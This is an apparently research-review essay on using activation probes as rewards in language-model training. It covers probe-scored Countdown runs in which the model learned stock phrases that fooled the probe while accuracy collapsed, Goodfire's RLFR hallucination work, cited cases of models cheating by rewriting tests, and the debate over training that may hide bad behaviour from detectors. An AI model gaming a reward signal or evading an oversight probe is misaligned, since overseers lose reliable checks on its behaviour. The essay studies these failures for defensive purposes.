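The probe is a logistic regression on one activation from layer 16, taken at the marker that closes the model's reasoning. On held-out problems, it reached an AUROC of 0.98 for the checker-trained model, while an equivalent probe on the starting model reached 0.90. Within a single problem its AUROC averaged 0.93, so most of its accuracy doesn't come from recognising hard problems. The model has usually written out an equation by the time it closes its reasoning, which makes classification easier. Probes at random points in the reasoning reached an AUROC of only 0.56.

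### Selecting answers and stopping early

On 406 new problems, the checker-trained model's first answer was right 54.9 per cent of the time. Using the probe to pick the best of 16 answers raised this to 67.0 per cent. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the probe's AUROC was 0.974, the gain was 8.6 percentage points.

The probe's score can also determine when to stop sampling. The model writes one answer at a time and stops at the first one that scores above 0.95, or after 16 answers. Accuracy was 67.5 per cent with an average of 6.3 answers per problem. This is only half a point, or two problems, better than best-of-16, so the benefit is that it needs 60 per cent fewer samples.

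Most of the remaining samples probably go to problems the model fails to solve. If a third of the problems never produced a high-scoring answer, they would take 16 samples each and account for 5.3 of the average 6.3 samples per problem. The other problems would need only about 1.5 samples each. A second threshold for giving up on a problem might therefore save more samples, at the risk of missing a late success. Generating answers one after another takes longer than generating them in parallel, even when it uses fewer tokens.

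Stopping early is also less selective, because the rule returns the first answer above the threshold even if a later one would have scored higher. If half of the answers to a problem pass, the selection pressure is about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, compared with up to 1.8 nats for best-of-16.

Yeung and Ramaswamy report another gain that depends less on the probe. Their evaluation program often failed to stop the model after its first answer, so most samples contained several answers, and the checker counted the last by default. Using the probe to decide when to commit to an answer raised accuracy from 57.4 to 66.1 per cent. But judging by their breakdown of the samples, always taking the first answer would have given 63.6 per cent, so only about 2.5 of the 8.7 points come from the probe's scores. The scores did closely track whether the answers were correct. In the 490 samples that began with a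 correct answer and ended with a wrong one, the average score fell from 0.856 to 0.154.

Choosing among Countdown answers does not require a probe, because the checking program can identify the correct ones. A LessWrong post, *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, makes this point about the same base model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Its author trained the model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the checker. A probe detected the resulting cheating almost perfectly, but a simple text search also finds it, because the model cheated by copying a value from the prompt. Countdown is still a useful test, because the checker shows exactly when the probe's score stops matching whether an answer is correct.

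### The probe as the only reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy then used the probe's score instead of the checker's as the training reward. The checker still scored the answers, but its scores did not affect the updates. Run A began from the checker-trained model, whose answers the probe had been trained on, and Run B began from the starting model.

| Step | Run A: probe | Run A: checker | Run A: KL | Run B: probe | Run B: checker | Run B: KL |
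|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.452 | 0.572 | 0.00 | 0.471 | 0.298 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.08 | 0.863 | 0.190 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 0.687 | 0.528 | 0.23 | 0.957 | 0.215 | 0.28 |
| 60 | 0.947 | 0.385 | 0.26 | 0.990 | 0.203 | 0.29 |
| 99 | 0.991 | 0.321 | 0.37 | 0.990 | 0.166 | 0.54 |

In both runs the probe's score climbed to 0.99 while the checker's fell, from 0.572 to 0.321 in run A and from 0.298 to 0.166 in run B. Over the first 20 steps, the checker's score barely changed in run A but fell by more than a third in run B. Yeung and Ramaswamy found that probes carry over between the two initial models with an AUROC of at least 0.95, so the probe was probably still accurate when run B began, but training over-optimised against it anyway.

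The checker's column is labelled accuracy, but it seems to be the average score, including the 0.1 given for readable wrong answers. In a separate evaluation, run B's final model got 7.3 to 7.7 per cent of its answers right. If all the other answers were readable, the average score would be about 0.075 + 0.1 × 0.925 = 0.17, which matches the 0.166 in the table. The same calculation fits run A, whose final model got 23.6 per cent of its first answers right. Real accuracy therefore fell from about 55 to 24 per cent in run A and from 29 to 7 per cent in run B.

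### Stock phrases instead of arithmetic

To find out what the probe had rewarded, Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock phrase in the model's reasoning, including "let me", "step by step", "therefore", numbered steps and verification phrases such as "this works". The table compares the checker-trained model with the final model of run B, using 8,000 answers from each.

| | Checker-trained model | Run B, final model |
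|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60.7% | 7.7% |
| Average number of phrase types | 2.00 | 4.32 |
| Answers with at least three types | 15.1% | 100% |
| Correlation between phrase types and correctness | 0.32 | 0.03 |

The checker-trained model used more of these phrases when it was right, so the probe could have learned to count them as evidence of a correct answer. The probe must also have used better evidence, since a correlation of 0.32 is far too weak to explain an AUROC of 0.98. But a linear probe adds up its evidence, so enough weak evidence can outweigh a strong sign of error.

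Suppose correct arithmetic adds 4 to the sum w · h + b, each type of phrase adds 1, and b is −4. With two types of phrase, a correct answer has a sum of 2 and scores 0.88, while a wrong one has a sum of −2 and scores 0.12. A wrong answer with all seven types has a sum of 3 and scores 0.95. The checker-trained model might almost never write such an answer, so the error hardly affects the probe's AUROC, but training the model to raise the probe's score can make such answers its usual output.

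On the problem with 97, 11 and 46, run B's model opened with "Let me analyze this step by step" and gave the answer (97 − 11) − (46 − 97). This uses 97 twice and equals 137 instead of the target, 62. On another problem it used all four numbers correctly but reached 84 instead of 25.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison has weaknesses. Run B began from the starting model, and Yeung and Ramaswamy don't report how often that model used the phrases. Some of the drop in correlation is also expected because every answer now has at least three types and hardly any answer is right, so neither quantity varies much. A more direct test would add the phrases to wrong answers from the original model and measure whether their scores rise. As a possible remedy, Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest rewriting correct and incorrect solutions in the same neutral style before training the probe, but they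 did not try this.

It is less certain what run A exploited. Yeung and Ramaswamy write that its model learned to ramble, giving many answers in a row, while run B's learned to commit to one. But they explain in an appendix that the sampling program used in training stopped each sample at its first answer, and that the probe read the activation from before that answer began, so additional answers could not have earned any reward. The rambling appeared only in evaluation, and they attribute it to a mismatch in the end-of-text token.

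### Which copy of the model the probe read

Yeung and Ramaswamy took the probe's input activations from what they call a frozen reference model, but they reloaded that model from the latest checkpoint each round. Training therefore kept changing the model that produced the activations, even though the probe's own weights stayed fixed.

Training could therefore raise the score by changing the text or by changing the activations behind it. The stock phrases show that the text changed. To test whether the activations also changed, someone could have the original model read the final model's answers and apply the probe to the original model's activations. If the answers still scored about 0.99, the text alone would be enough to fool the probe. A much lower score would mean that training had also changed the activations.

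Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) made this comparison in a related setting in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could cheat by rewriting the tests, and used a probe on the current model's activations to penalise suspected cheating. The model first learned forms of cheating that the probe would have missed even on the original model's activations. The activations shifted later, when cheating was already common. If the Countdown runs followed the same pattern, the stock phrases appeared before any change in the activations.

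Yeung and Ramaswamy call the cause of the failure "gradient access", although no gradient passed through the probe in either their study or Wong and colleagues'. Wong and colleagues found that a penalty in the reward was enough to shift the activations.

### Training itself or the amount of optimisation

Using the probe's score to pick the best of 16 outputs improved accuracy by 12 points, but training on the same score ruined it. Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute the difference to whether the probe was used for selection or for training. The training runs may also have optimised the score much more strongly, in which case a search over enough outputs could have failed too.

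Yeung and Ramaswamy never state the unit of the KL column, so it doesn't settle this. If the unit is nats per whole answer, run A ended at 0.37 nats, less than the 0.43 that choosing the best of three answers can reach. Training would then be far more harmful than search at the same pressure.

This reading has a problem, though. If the score depended only on the text, raising its average from 0.452 to 0.991 would take at least as much KL divergence as there is between two coins that land heads with those probabilities:

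0.991 ln(0.991 / 0.452) + 0.009 ln(0.009 / 0.548) = 0.74 nats.

That is twice the reported figure, and the same calculation for run B gives 0.70 nats, compared with a reported 0.54. Either much of the rise came from changed activations, or the column shows an average per token, which training programs often report. For an answer of 100 tokens, 0.37 nats per token would be 37 nats in total, about twenty times the limit for best-of-16. The comparison with search therefore depends on whether the figures are per token or per answer, which Yeung and Ramaswamy would have to specify.

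The probe's scores can also be compared directly, without KL. The checker-trained model's answers scored above 0.98 on a third of problems, and 99.2 per cent of those answers were right. Run A's final answers averaged 0.991, but only about a quarter were right. Training had evidently led the model to produce answers unlike those the probe had learned from. A frozen model could in principle write the same answers, but they would be very unlikely to appear among 16 samples.

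The amount of optimisation mattered within run A, since the checker's score held steady for about 20 steps before it collapsed. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, training on a proxy first raised the gold score and later lowered it. Run A had no such early gain, perhaps because the model had already trained on the exact checker.

Wong and colleagues varied the strength of the probe's penalty and ran each setting with ten random seeds. When the probe accounted for more of the reward, the activations tended to shift further, but the correlation was weak (magnitude 0.24). Stronger penalties also reduced cheating. This suggests that the degree of optimisation affects the outcome even when the training method is the same, but it doesn't rule out a separate effect of training. To separate the two effects, researchers could run a search and a training run against the same truly frozen copy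 until both reached the same average score, then compare their accuracy.

### Did the probed direction become causal?

Yeung and Ramaswamy interpret a further test as a sign that optimisation turned the probe's direction, w, from one that only predicted correctness into one that partly controlled it. They added a multiple of w to the activation at the end of the reasoning, let the model write its answer and compared the accuracy with that after adding a random direction of the same length. On the checker-trained model, accuracy with w was between 0.072 lower and 0.021 higher than with the random direction, depending on the strength. On run A's final model, it was 0.083 higher at the middle of three strengths.

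As a control, the study repeated the test on the same final model with a second direction, from a probe at words such as "perfect" and "this works". The table gives percentage accuracy at the middle strength.

| Direction tested on run A's final model | No direction added | Tested direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe's direction | 23.7 | 25.3 | 17.0 |
| The second direction | 27.8 | 24.2 | 25.8 |

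The difference of 0.083 comes from about 97 cases, so its standard error is

√(0.253 × 0.747 / 97 + 0.170 × 0.830 / 97) ≈ 0.058.

The effect is 1.4 standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 15 per cent of the time. It is also the highest of three results. At the greatest strength, the probe's direction did 0.052 worse than the random one. (Testing both directions on the same cases could make the comparison somewhat more precise than this calculation assumes.)

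Most of the difference between the two directions comes from the random one, which lowered accuracy by 6.7 points, while the probe's direction raised it by only 1.6. In the control experiment, a random direction at the same strength gave 25.8 per cent accuracy. The two random results differ by more than the effect Yeung and Ramaswamy report, and the probe's direction has no advantage over the second.

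The earlier finding that the direction was "causally inert" is also uncertain. The standard error is about 0.07, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. The vector was also added after the model had finished reasoning, which may be too late to change an equation it had already written down. A convincing test would need several hundred cases, many random directions and probably an earlier point of intervention.

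### Keeping the exact check in the reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy tried two ways of using the probe in training without making it the only reward. Both began from the starting model and ran for 100 steps. The table shows how often the first answer was right.

| Use of the probe in training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model, before training | 29.0 |
| None: the checker's score is the reward | 58.3 |
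| Reward is the probe's score times the checker's | 61.1 |
| Probe chooses which samples to train on | 59.8 |
| Probe's score is the reward (run B) | 7.3 |

The middle three rows come from 500 problems, 94 of which overlap with the training problems. The first and last rows may come from a different set, but the gap is too large for this to matter.

Multiplying the two scores limits the reward for a wrong answer. A wrong answer with a probe score of 1 gets a reward of 0.1, while a correct answer with a probe score of 0.9 gets 0.9. The model can therefore gain much more reward by solving the problem than by raising the probe score alone.

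This only weakens the exploit, although Yeung and Ramaswamy describe it as blocked. If a model gives four readable wrong answers with probe scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the rewards are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, and RLOO still favours the highest-scoring wrong answer, with a small advantage of 0.04. GRPO, a common alternative to RLOO, usually divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so this difference would have as much influence as one between right and wrong answers. Giving wrong answers a reward of zero would avoid the problem. The product also favours correct answers with higher probe scores, so it could still encourage stock phrases, though not at the direct expense of accuracy.

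*H²R* (2026) tests a similar safeguard on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with an additional reward for the reasoning process. Accuracy was 45.65 per cent when only correct answers could earn this reward, 41.30 per cent with a softer rule and 39.13 per cent with no restriction. These figures match 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46, so the safeguard's advantage may be only two or three problems. Without the restriction, 34.2 per cent of incorrect answers earned a high process score.

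Multiplying the two scores can also help when the checker is the weaker of the two. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), the second score comes from a discriminator, a model that distinguishes the trained model's answers from human examples. On a Countdown programming task with an easily fooled checker, adding the scores still rewarded cheating, but multiplying them reduced the reward to zero once the discriminator detected the cheating. On a bug-fixing task, adding or multiplying the scores made little difference.

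If both scores miss the same errors, multiplying the scores does not protect against those errors. The flawed checker in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tests only the last two digits of a twelve-digit answer, so an answer can get full marks even if the other ten digits are wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that training a 4-billion-parameter model on an overly generous checker produced lower true reward than training on an exact checker in every replication run.

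The second design uses the probe as a filter. The model writes eight answers to each problem, and only the four with the highest probe scores affect the update, with the checker's score as their reward. If the probe scores a wrong answer highly, that answer stays in the batch and gets a low reward from the checker, so training tends to discourage the probe's mistakes instead of reinforcing them. However, half the answers go unused, including many wrong ones the model could have learned from.

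Yeung and Ramaswamy emphasise that the filter halved the average number of answers per sample, from 1.83 to 0.91, and conclude that the model learned to commit early. But no training sample contained more than one answer, so the filter cannot have selected directly for fewer answers. An average of 0.91 also means that at least 9 per cent of samples contained no answer.

Neither design clearly improved accuracy. The 2.8-point gain from the product is 3.6 standard errors if all 8,000 answers are treated as independent, but the 16 answers to each problem are not. With one answer per problem, Yeung and Ramaswamy give a p-value of about 0.18, which appears to be one-sided. Averaging the 16 answers and comparing the two models problem by problem would use the data better. It would still leave out variation between training runs, and a run with a different random seed could easily differ by a few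 points.

A third design, which they programmed but did not test, keeps the checker's score as the reward and uses the probe only for the number subtracted from it:

A_i = r_i − (average probe score of the other answers)

The subtracted number is called a baseline. Because it doesn't depend on answer i, it leaves the average update unchanged and affects only the noise. The design should be safe because fooling the probe can't increase the model's reward, but it should also bring little benefit. A probe this accurate gives nearly the same scores as the checker, and RLOO already has the checker's score for every answer.

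Of the three designs, only the two that kept the exact check in the reward worked. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that the outcome improves as the probe's influence on training decreases, but their results don't establish such a gradual relationship. The product gives the probe more influence than the filter does and had slightly higher accuracy, although the difference could be noise.

In Wong and colleagues' experiments, flawed tests let the model earn reward by cheating. Filtering out the samples that their probe flagged, instead of penalising them, prevented the activations from shifting. The model still learned to cheat in ways that the probe didn't flag, because the tests continued to reward those samples.

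## Training on a probe to reduce hallucination: RLFR

The Countdown runs collapsed on a task where a short program could have supplied the reward. A probe would be more useful as a reward where no such program exists, for example in reducing hallucinations, the false claims that language models state as fact. Checking a claim usually means searching the web, which is expensive to do millions of times. Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, instead trained Google's Gemma 3 12B on probe scores and report no collapse (*Features as Rewards*, 2026). They call the method RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards).

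### From a flagged claim to a reward

The questions come from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 prompts on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemma's long answers to them contain about 64 checkable claims each, and four probes handle these claims:

1. The localisation probe, a small transformer, predicts for each token whether it belongs to the same claim as the token before it. This marks out the claims in the text.
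2. The classification probe reads the activations across a claim and estimates the probability that it is false. A claim that scores 0.7 or more is flagged.
3. A separate prompt tells Gemma that a grader has flagged the claim. Gemma chooses to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a short passage (an intervention) that does so.
4. If the passage is a correction, the correction probe estimates the probability that it fixes the error without adding a new one. If it is a retraction, the retraction probe estimates the probability that it withdraws the right part of the claim.

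In one answer, Gemma cited a 1984 book called *Machine Learning* by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. In its intervention, the trained model wrote that no such book is known and that Valiant had published this work in research papers.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, produced all the labels. It extracted about 5 million claims from Gemma's answers and checked each one twice with web search. If the two checks disagreed, the claim counted as undecided. Gemini also graded about 659,000 of the untrained model's interventions on false claims. Only 15 per cent of the corrections succeeded, compared with 69 per cent of the retractions, so the probes had many failures to learn from. On held-out questions, the classification probe reached an AUROC of 0.94. Prasad and colleagues also checked that the probes were calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 70 per cent confidence are right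 about 70 per cent of the time.

During training, the probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes text from the model being trained. The score therefore depends only on the text, as it does in a search. Yeung and Ramaswamy instead reloaded their "frozen" model from the latest checkpoint each round.

The original Gemma also judges each intervention. Unreadable passages get −0.2, and vague ones get 0, as do those that don't carry out the chosen action. The rest get the probe's score s, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. Because retractions are easier, they earn only

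0.65 × (s − λ),

with s − λ kept within the same limits. After each round, λ changes by 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4). If 70 per cent of interventions are retractions, it rises by 0.06. With λ = 0.3 and s = 0.9, a retraction earns 0.39, while a sufficiently specific correction with the same score earns 0.9.

The reward applies only to interventions, so Gemma is not rewarded for making fewer false claims or for making false claims that the classification probe fails to flag.

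### Where the 58 per cent comes from

On 999 test prompts, the untrained model made an average of 17.5 false claims per answer, as judged by Gemini. The trained model made 15.8 without interventions, and 9.6 when the system inserted each intervention into the answer and let the model continue from there. The interventions resolved about 3.1 of those 9.6 but made 0.9 true claims false, leaving 7.4 false claims per answer, 58 per cent fewer than the untrained model made.

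The table shows each part of the reduction as a percentage of the untrained model's false claims.

| System | Fewer false claims in uninterrupted text | Effect of inserted interventions on later text | Claims resolved, net | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, interventions inserted | 0 | 25.9 | 5.0 | 30.9 |
| RLFR, interventions kept separate | 10.0 | 0 | 21.3 | 31.4 |
| RLFR, interventions inserted | 10.0 | 34.7 | 11.8 | 56.6 |
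| RLFR, inserted, best-of-32 | 10.0 | 35.4 | 12.5 | 58.0 |

Flagging claims and interrupting the answer produce more than half of the reduction in hallucination, without any training. Training adds about 26 points. Best-of-32 sampling adds 1.4 points, which is within the variation between random seeds.

Inserted interventions help because the model stops building on claims it has withdrawn, and perhaps because they make it more cautious. The model also makes fewer claims, 59 per answer instead of 64. As a share of all claims, hallucinations fall by about 55 per cent. In about 3 per cent of answers, a mistaken intervention disrupted the rest of the answer. In one such answer, the model denied knowing the court case it had been asked about, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

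Best-of-N selection helped much more before training than after. Here it takes a majority vote among the sampled interventions on whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, then picks the highest-scoring intervention of the winning kind. The untrained model resolved 17 per cent of correctly flagged false claims with one intervention, 31 per cent with best-of-32 and 34 per cent with best-of-256. When Gemma instead rated its own interventions from 1 to 10, best-of-256 resolved only 22 per cent. The trained model resolved 52 per cent with one intervention and 55 per cent with best-of-32, so training had already achieved most of the improvement that selection could provide.

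Fine-tuning Gemma on the probes' labelled data, without reinforcement learning, reduced hallucination by a total of 39.4 per cent with inserted interventions. This result comes from a single seed. In an earlier version of the project, Prasad and colleagues used Gemma's own ratings as the training reward, and the model hallucinated more.

### What the model learned to do

The next table shows the trained model's interventions over time, with one intervention per flagged claim and no insertion. The figures are averages over three seeds, calculated from Prasad and colleagues' full results.

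| Training step | False claims corrected (%) | False claims properly retracted (%) | True claims left standing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 13 | 37 |
| 60 | 3 | 50 | 5 |
| 180 | 12 | 32 | under 1 |
| 300 | 13 | 43 | under 1 |
| 360 | 17 | 36 | 0 |

The model first learned to retract false claims, and the rising λ then pushed it towards correcting them. Between steps 300 and 360, the share of false claims resolved fell from 56 to 52 per cent. This may only reflect the shift towards corrections, which fail more often than retractions, but it could also be an early sign of over-optimisation. Comparing the probes' average score with Gemini's grades at both steps would help to distinguish between these explanations.

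The last column shows a flaw in the reward. About one flagged claim in eight is true, but the model gets no reward for standing by it and some reward for any acceptable correction or retraction. It therefore learned never to stand by a flagged claim. In one correction, it objected that no such sculptor was known, when the sculptor was apparently a made-up party in an example about contract law. The model did not trick the probes here, since they had been trained only on interventions on false claims. The 58 per cent figure already accounts for this damage.

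The corrections may also have a stock form. Prasad and colleagues print a random selection, and most of these deny that something exists and then add a general statement. In a list of causes of low blood volume, for instance, the model replaced an invented traffic accident with "internal bleeding or dehydration", and Gemini accepted this as a fix. That form suits invented details, but it could also be a habit that scores well with both the probe and Gemini, like the Countdown model's stock phrases. The reward limits this by capping a correction's score at 0.65 if it is less specific than the original claim.

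### The probes after training, and who checked the results

When applied to the trained model's activations in uninterrupted text, the monitoring probes (localisation and classification) caught 61 per cent of false claims, compared with 62 per cent for the untrained model. Of the claims they flagged, 88 per cent were false. With inserted interventions, the probes caught 56 per cent of the trained model's false claims and 62 per cent of the untrained model's. But training never rewarded the model for evading these two probes, so their accuracy is little evidence of how a probe would perform if it did.

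Training rewarded the model for scoring well on the correction and retraction probes, which could have shifted the activations they read. To check, Prasad and colleagues ran best-of-32 on the trained model's interventions twice, once with activations from the trained model and once with activations from the original. The success rates were almost identical, at 55.3 and 55.5 per cent. This comparison might not reveal a moderate loss of probe accuracy, because best-of-32 improved on a single intervention by only 3 points, but the Countdown study has no such comparison.

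Gemini measured hallucinations without using the probes' scores, but it also supplied the labels used to train the probes. Jao and Lampinen's audits have the same weakness, although web search should make it less serious in this case. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 claims and graded interventions by hand, using their own searches, but don't report how often they agreed with Gemini. Goodfire has published some answers from before and after training, which others could grade with a different judge.

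Gemma's other abilities seem mostly unaffected. Its score changed by at most one point on nine of ten standard benchmarks, and fell from 69.2 to 67.2 per cent on the tenth, MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Some of these tests may be too crude to detect damage. Before RLFR, Gemma scored only 23.3 per cent on MATH in this setup, while Google reports 83.8. Prasad and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in prompting and scoring. When Gemini compared uninterrupted answers from Gemma before and after RLFR, it chose the RLFR-trained model's answer in 508 of 999 cases.

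### What the probe saves

Prasad and colleagues estimate that grading every intervention with Gemini for the first 300 steps would have cost 344,064 dollars in search fees alone. Computing the probes' rewards cost 3,818 dollars, about 90 times less. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a blog post about the paper, puts the cost of the whole training run at about 2,500 dollars, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's higher figure for the rewards alone.

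The factor of 90 excludes the cost of labeling the probes' training data. At the same 3.5 cents per request, grading the 659,000 interventions used to train the two reward probes would have cost about $23,000. With that included, the probes were about 13 times cheaper than Gemini for a single run. Further runs could reuse the probes, which would bring the ratio closer to 90.

### Why RLFR might have avoided a collapse

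Goodfire's main explanation is the frozen copy. In its blog post, Goodfire argues that because no gradient can flow through the probes, the model learns to write text that scores well instead of producing activations that fool them. But no gradient passed through the probe in Wong and colleagues' experiments either, and the activations still shifted. The frozen copy removes the reward for shifting them. It would not have prevented the Countdown model's stock phrases if the words alone were enough to fool the probe.

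Training length is unlikely to explain the difference. Countdown's run B was already doing worse by step 20, while RLFR ran for 360 steps with 32,768 interventions per step. Steps in the two studies aren't equivalent, but RLFR clearly involved more than a little optimisation.

RLFR also penalises drift from a reference model, using a small multiple of the KL divergence between the two. Training replaces the reference with the current model every 192 steps, so the penalty ties the model only loosely to the original. By the end of training, the model differed from the original by 0.013 to 0.019 nats per token on factual claims, which would add up to roughly 15 nats over 1,000 such tokens.

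The narrow task seems a more promising explanation. An intervention is a short passage about one claim, and a separate judge rejects passages that are unreadable or vague. The limit of 0.95 also removes any reward for pushing a score to the extreme, which both Countdown runs did. And the model could easily get more reward honestly, by retracting claims it was unsure of.

Prasad and colleagues don't test whether the model would collapse without any one of these features. Their checkpoints show how the results changed up to step 360, and the best-of-32 comparison suggests that the activations stayed readable, but neither shows why the model didn't collapse. The most informative experiment would be to repeat the run with the probes reading the trained model's own activations.

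### The dispute over training on interpretability tools

Before the paper appeared, Goodfire's plans had already drawn criticism on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Critics referred to *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), in which Zvi Mowshowitz uses that name for training an AI with interpretability techniques. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes an earlier version of the argument against such training, made by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2022. He wrote that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly thoughts that are harder to detect.

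*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares training against a detector to natural selection. Training keeps producing new bad behaviours, the detector removes those it catches, and those it misses survive. The paper would accept the technique if developers ran their safety evaluations on the model from before this training and released that model too. Other studies have found that models can learn to evade a probe when trained against it.

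Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* accepts that simple versions of the technique fail in this way. It recommends against "fighting backprop", which means using interpretability to block something that the training data strongly push the model to learn. It cites RLFR as an example that kept working over billions of tokens of training. To keep interpretability available for audits, it suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another.

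Neel Nanda, a co-author of Wong and colleagues' study, defends the research in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*. He argues that all training optimises some proxy, and that whether internal signals are worse proxies than outputs is an empirical question. Internal signals might also show things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew it was being watched. He thinks an intervention only needs to be harder for training to get around than the desired behaviour is to learn. He is more worried about retraining a probe every hundred steps or so, since this could teach the model to make its activations unreadable to any probe. If the probe is fixed, researchers could probably train a new one afterwards.

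In the comments, critics reply that safety work needs a detector that has never been used in training. Developers who train only on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning and its activations. But if bad behaviour disappears after they train on the activations, it may just be hidden. Nanda answers that activations can be read in many ways, so other kinds of probe may still work after training breaks one. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the final test.

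People also disagree about what companies would do with a working method. One commenter objects mainly that Goodfire might sell such tools to leading AI developers, and another expects developers to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it hides bad behaviour. Nanda thinks that Goodfire has other plans and that the technique would be too much trouble for developers to adopt soon, but a commenter estimates that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days.

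RLFR supports Goodfire's narrower claim that a probe can serve as a reward without becoming useless. It doesn't test the case that worries critics most, because the model was rewarded for openly correcting claims and gained nothing by hiding false ones from the detector. Gemini could also check the claims by looking up the facts. For a property such as deceptive intent, there may be no outside source to check against, and it would be much harder to notice that a probe had stopped working.

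## How to detect that a probe is being exploited

A team can start testing the probe before any search, while it is still easy to retrain. These tests look for shortcuts, which are features that often appear in correct outputs in the training data but don't depend on the output being correct. Search or training can later produce the same features in incorrect outputs, as happened with the Countdown model's stock phrases.

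### Control tasks

A flexible probe can reach high accuracy by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this by training probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared, and trained the probes again. A probe has to learn these random tags word by word. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real tags and on the random tags its selectivity.

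| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger network was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real tags, but it was far better at memorising random ones. Using fewer hidden units, training on fewer examples and penalising large weights could each make a network more selective. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular safeguard at the time, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

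To test a correctness probe, a team could give each problem a random label, train the probe to predict that label from answers to the problem, and test it on further answers to the same problems. If the probe predicts the labels well, it can recognise individual problems, and the team should trust only its results on new problems. This check matters most for larger probes, such as ReProbe or STEP's network with 512 hidden units.

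Detecting a shortcut that holds across problems, such as answer length, takes a control built around the suspected shortcut. Random labels would miss it, because a probe that measured only length would do badly on them and well on real labels, and so would look highly selective. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* predict whether copying an activation from a chain of reasoning into another run lets the model recover the answer. Copying works more often for activations from early in the chain, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the study shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which preserves each position's success rate, and trains control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for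 Qwen 2.5 7B. A team worried about length could similarly shuffle labels among answers of similar length.

Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe got 74 per cent of the random tags right, only 20 points below its accuracy on real tags, although the study's other tests had suggested that it learned little by itself. Activations that identify each word may make it easy to recover a random tag assigned to that word, so low selectivity does not necessarily mean that the probe memorised the tags.

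### Leakage checks and transfer

In an audit, the probe can learn the shortcut from its labels. The judge's prompt in Jao and Lampinen's study names the behaviour under audit, so the judge could give too high a score to a conversation that only discusses the behaviour, and the probe would learn that error. The probe could also pick up the scenario's wording directly from the activations. Jao and Lampinen list five checks, two on the judge and three on the probe.

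| Check | What the team does | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Removes behaviour names, scenario labels and the auditor's instructions, then has the judge score again | The scores change a lot |
| Metadata only | Shows the judge the system prompt and scenario without any of the target's replies | The scores are above the minimum |
| New scenarios | Trains the probe on some scenarios and tests it on others | Accuracy falls |
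| Scenario alone | Trains a probe on the scenario's activations, before the target has replied | The probe does better than chance |
| Control task | Permutes the labels across scenarios and retrains the probe | The probe still scores well |

Jao and Lampinen write that they apply these checks before trusting an experiment's scores, but they don't publish the results. The fourth check can be misread. Some scenarios may bring out a behaviour more often, so a probe could predict the judge's scores from the scenario without any leak. That still doesn't help during a search, because all the candidates share one scenario.

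Jao and Lampinen do publish a transfer study from an earlier stage of the project, when their probes detected whether a conversation showed a behaviour. Such probes are trained on pairs of conversations, one with the behaviour and one without. They made the pairs in four ways, trained probes on each kind, and tested each probe on all four. The table gives AUROC for Gemma 3 4B and 12B together.

| How they made the contrasting conversation | Own test set | Average on the other three |
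|---|---|---|
| Resampled it from an earlier turn | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Made a minimal edit to the reply | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Had a separate model write the reply | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Changed the system prompt | 0.94 | 0.43 |

The two probes that looked best did worst on other data. They scored 0.35 and 0.32 on each other's test sets, so they ranked most pairs in the wrong order. Jao and Lampinen think one had learned the separate model's writing style and the other the length of the reply. An ordinary held-out test could not have revealed this, because its examples contained the same shortcut as the training data.

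Training on an equal mix of all four kinds gave an average of 0.72, compared with 0.61 for the best single kind. This comparison favors the mixture because it had trained on some of every kind it was tested on. If each single-source probe's average also includes test data of the kind it was trained on, the best of them reach about 0.62, so mixing still helps. Finding out whether mixing protects against an unfamiliar kind of data would require training on three kinds and testing on the fourth.

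### Testing the probe on the search's own candidates

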